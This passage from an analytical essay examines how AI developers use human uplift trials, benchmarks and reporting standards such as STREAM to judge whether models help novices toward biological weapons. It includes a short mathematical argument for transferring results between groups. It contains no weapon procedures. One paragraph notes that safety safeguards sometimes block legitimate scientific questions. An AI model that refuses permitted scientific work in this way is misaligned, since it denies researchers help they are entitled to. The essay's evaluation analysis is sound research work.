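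The simulated laboratory may be relevant to novices in a different way. If a model could run most of the work through automated equipment, the user's bench skills would hardly matter, and the difference between a technician and a film graduate would be much less important. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for studies of a similar case, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or a commercial robotic laboratory carry it out. A simulation can't establish that this would work, because a simulated experiment goes wrong only in the ways its designers thought of.

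Anthropic has relied more on trials with people. Its planning trials, such as the one that informed its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, test people directly, so their results don't depend on inferring human performance from benchmark scores. Applying those results to a different group of people still requires an inference, which nobody outside the company can check without knowing the participants' education. Google DeepMind's current wording would require a different inference, because its threshold is about actors' resources. Even a study with ideal participants would not show what equipment and staff such people could afford.

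### When a result carries over

A developer will never have a separate trial for every kind of person, so it has to draw conclusions about some groups from others. Some of these conclusions are sound. Let *a*₁ and *c*₁ be the success rates of a less trained group with and without AI, and *a*₂ and *c*₂ the rates for a more trained group. Suppose that, with the same AI model, the more trained group does at least as well as the less trained one:

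*a*₁ ≤ *a*₂

The less trained group's uplift is *a*₁ − *c*₁, which can't be more than *a*₁. It therefore can't be more than *a*₂ either:

*U*₁ ≤ *a*₂

If only 5% of biologists succeed at a task with a model's help, the model can raise novices' success rate by at most five percentage points. This is a good way to rule out a large effect on novices without testing any.

The more trained group's uplift is *a*₂ − *c*₂. Because *a*₂ is at least *a*₁,

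*U*₂ ≥ *a*₁ − *c*₂

If half of a group of laypersons succeed with AI, and only 10% of STEM graduates succeed without it, then AI must raise the graduates' success rate by at least 40 points. Researchers can calculate this without giving any graduates the model, as long as someone has measured the graduates' success rate with the internet alone. But if 60% of graduates succeed without AI, the same subtraction gives a minimum of −10 points, so the laypersons' success is evidence that many people can do the task, but not that AI helps graduates.

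Both results assume that more training never makes people do worse with AI, which is usually reasonable but can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A graduate who half remembers a biology course might overrule a correct answer that a layperson would have copied. The results also require accurate estimates, which small samples may not provide. If none of five biologists succeeds, the true success rate could still easily be 30% or more.

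Most published arguments need further premises. The most common step is from experts to novices, and it takes several forms. One is the argument that a model can help novices because it beats experts on a test. This follows only if novices can ask for the knowledge and recognise when it is wrong, and if no other obstacle would stop them. The DNA assembly task in the Active Site trial is a counterexample. The models scored very well against experts, but 16% of people with AI assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 18% of people without it.

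A model that gives experts no uplift may still help novices, because novices may be missing things the experts already know. A model that explains basic terms and standard methods could greatly improve a beginner's chances and add nothing for a virologist. When a trial by Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts using Claude 3, the result was only weak evidence about beginners. The formula above is different because it requires the experts to fail with the model, and experts who gain nothing may be succeeding both with and without it.

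A third version starts from a model that scores below experts. Righetti writes in the METR essay that companies could until recently point to such scores to help rule out danger. This argument works only if the task requires expert-level advice throughout. If competent but unexceptional advice would be enough, a model can be worse than a virologist and still far better than anyone a beginner could otherwise ask. The model's own score isn't a strict limit on what people can do with its help either, since people working with AI on the very difficult questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* did better than the best model alone.

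Experts' opinions about novices are a less obvious case of the same step. OpenAI's seven experts judged what other people could do with the model. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how quickly beginners learn. That experience is relevant, but experts may have forgotten what they once found hard. Active Site's planners consulted experts and ran pilots, but still expected more than three times as many people in the control group to assemble the DNA as did.

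It is safer to apply a finding about laypersons to graduates when the laypersons succeeded than when they failed. If they failed, applying the finding assumes that whatever stopped them would also stop a graduate. In Reflection AI's trial, most people from outside science scored zero on their plans. If they failed because they couldn't tell which of the model's suggestions were relevant, a biology graduate with the same model might have discarded the irrelevant ones in minutes. The result, though accurate for laypersons, would then be badly misleading about the graduates in Anthropic's threshold.

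Applying results from written tasks to the laboratory assumes that people mainly lack a good plan and can learn the manual work in the time they have. In the Active Site trial, 29 people with AI had a workable plan for assembling DNA, and 17 of them still failed. Jia and colleagues would reply that the simplest route to causing harm needs only foundational laboratory skills, so failure at a demanding task should not reassure anyone. The trial gives them some support, because another 31 people with AI had an unworkable plan at their last attempt, which means bad plans stopped more people than bad technique did.

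Failing a written task doesn't show that someone would fail in the laboratory either. More than half of Active Site's control group grew human cells successfully, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any other resource. A person can learn a technique from a video and still be unable to write out the method well enough to satisfy a specialist. Amazon's and Reflection AI's participants had to write plans, so a low score could partly reflect weak technical writing.

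### Precaution and the pace of trials

Developers reasonably answer much of this by saying that they are deciding when to add safeguards, and that waiting for proof would be irresponsible. OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and can't definitively predict misuse. It argues that, given the stakes, it shouldn't wait for an attack before deciding how much protection is enough. It was planning laboratory studies of novices, but would not delay its safeguards until they finished.

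Direct evidence takes a long time to gather. According to Righetti's METR essay, a company usually plans to release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing its training, and companies launched four new leading models during the Active Site trial alone. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and Righetti thinks that finding skilled people to run such trials is harder than paying for them. He also points out that safeguards can take months to build. A company that started building them only after a trial had found a danger would therefore have none ready.

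This defence is strong when a developer decides to add protection, because the developer only needs to show that it can't rule out serious help to novices. A model outperforming most virologists on practical questions is good evidence for that, even if it doesn't prove that novices would succeed.

A developer can't rely on precaution to declare a model safe. In June 2025, OpenAI said that o3 was still below the High threshold, which implies that o3 would not give novices the kind of help the threshold describes. That claim needs evidence that could rule such help out. Showing that the model scores below scientists with doctorates is not enough, because a novice may not need advice that good. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although SecureBio found it no better than o3 on tasks where searching through many sources gave little advantage. Both decisions may have been reasonable,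 but they show how much can depend on judgement when nobody has tested novices.

Safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and whom they affect depends on whom the developer is worried about. OpenAI trains its models to give the public high-level explanations that are useful to experts, while leaving out the detail that a novice would need. This makes sense if novices are the main danger. But OpenAI's seven experts thought that graduate students and scientists from other fields had the most to gain from ChatGPT agent. If they were right, a high-level explanation might be all that some of those students and scientists needed, and the safeguard would work least well against the people whom the model helped most.

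Righetti's proposal for twice-yearly trials would make it more reliable to infer novices' performance from benchmark scores. He wants companies to keep running benchmarks on each release and to use the trials to find out how the scores relate to what real people can do. If novices' success rose steadily with scores on a particular test, that test would be a fair substitute for a trial until the next one. The Active Site trial provides one data point for this relationship, from one group of novices. Establishing the relationship would take several more trials with similar participants.

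### What reporting standards ask for

Better reporting would have prevented some of these confusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, several of which concern people. A developer has to state what type of actor it is worried about. For full marks, it must also justify its choice of test as a measure of the danger and mention any major limits on the test's relevance.

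If the developer compares a model with humans, STREAM requires it to report the number of people and their qualifications. For experts, this includes their specific fields and their education or professional experience. For full marks, the developer must also explain how it recruited them and disclose anything that might have made them unrepresentative, such as all coming from one research group. Other criteria cover how long people had, what resources they could use and how the developer motivated them. The model report itself must include all of this, even if another organisation tested the people and published the details elsewhere.

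OpenAI published the ChatGPT agent card a month before STREAM appeared, so it could not have followed the standard, but comparing the two shows what the criteria would change. For the protocol questions, OpenAI gave the number of scientists, their level of education and their minimum laboratory experience, but not their fields. For the virology questions, it gave only an "average human baseline" of 40%. STREAM would require OpenAI to say who these humans were. A score of 40% means something different if it came from virologists than if it came from undergraduates, and a reader who takes "average human" literally will think it came from the general public.

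*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. It notes that developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Publishing more of these details would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Some details of the tests are sensitive, but there is rarely a security reason to withhold a participant's degree subject or years of laboratory work.

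The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* discusses uplift studies only briefly, in an appendix, and is not a full standard for them. This gap matters because the participants largely determine what an uplift study can show, whereas a benchmark may involve no people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills part of the gap. But to connect a trial to a threshold, readers need to know not only the participants' expertise and experience with AI, but also how many of them fit the developer's own description of a novice and how those participants performed.

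Even careful authors can change which group they are describing without noticing. In STREAM's sample text, an imaginary developer first defines its novices as people with "no more than a STEM undergraduate degree", which includes people who have never studied science. A page later, the human novices it tests are STEM undergraduates, who score 60%. The developer treats any model score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If laypeople would have scored 30%, a model that scored 55% would pass as safe even though it scored far higher than many of the people the developer's definition covers.
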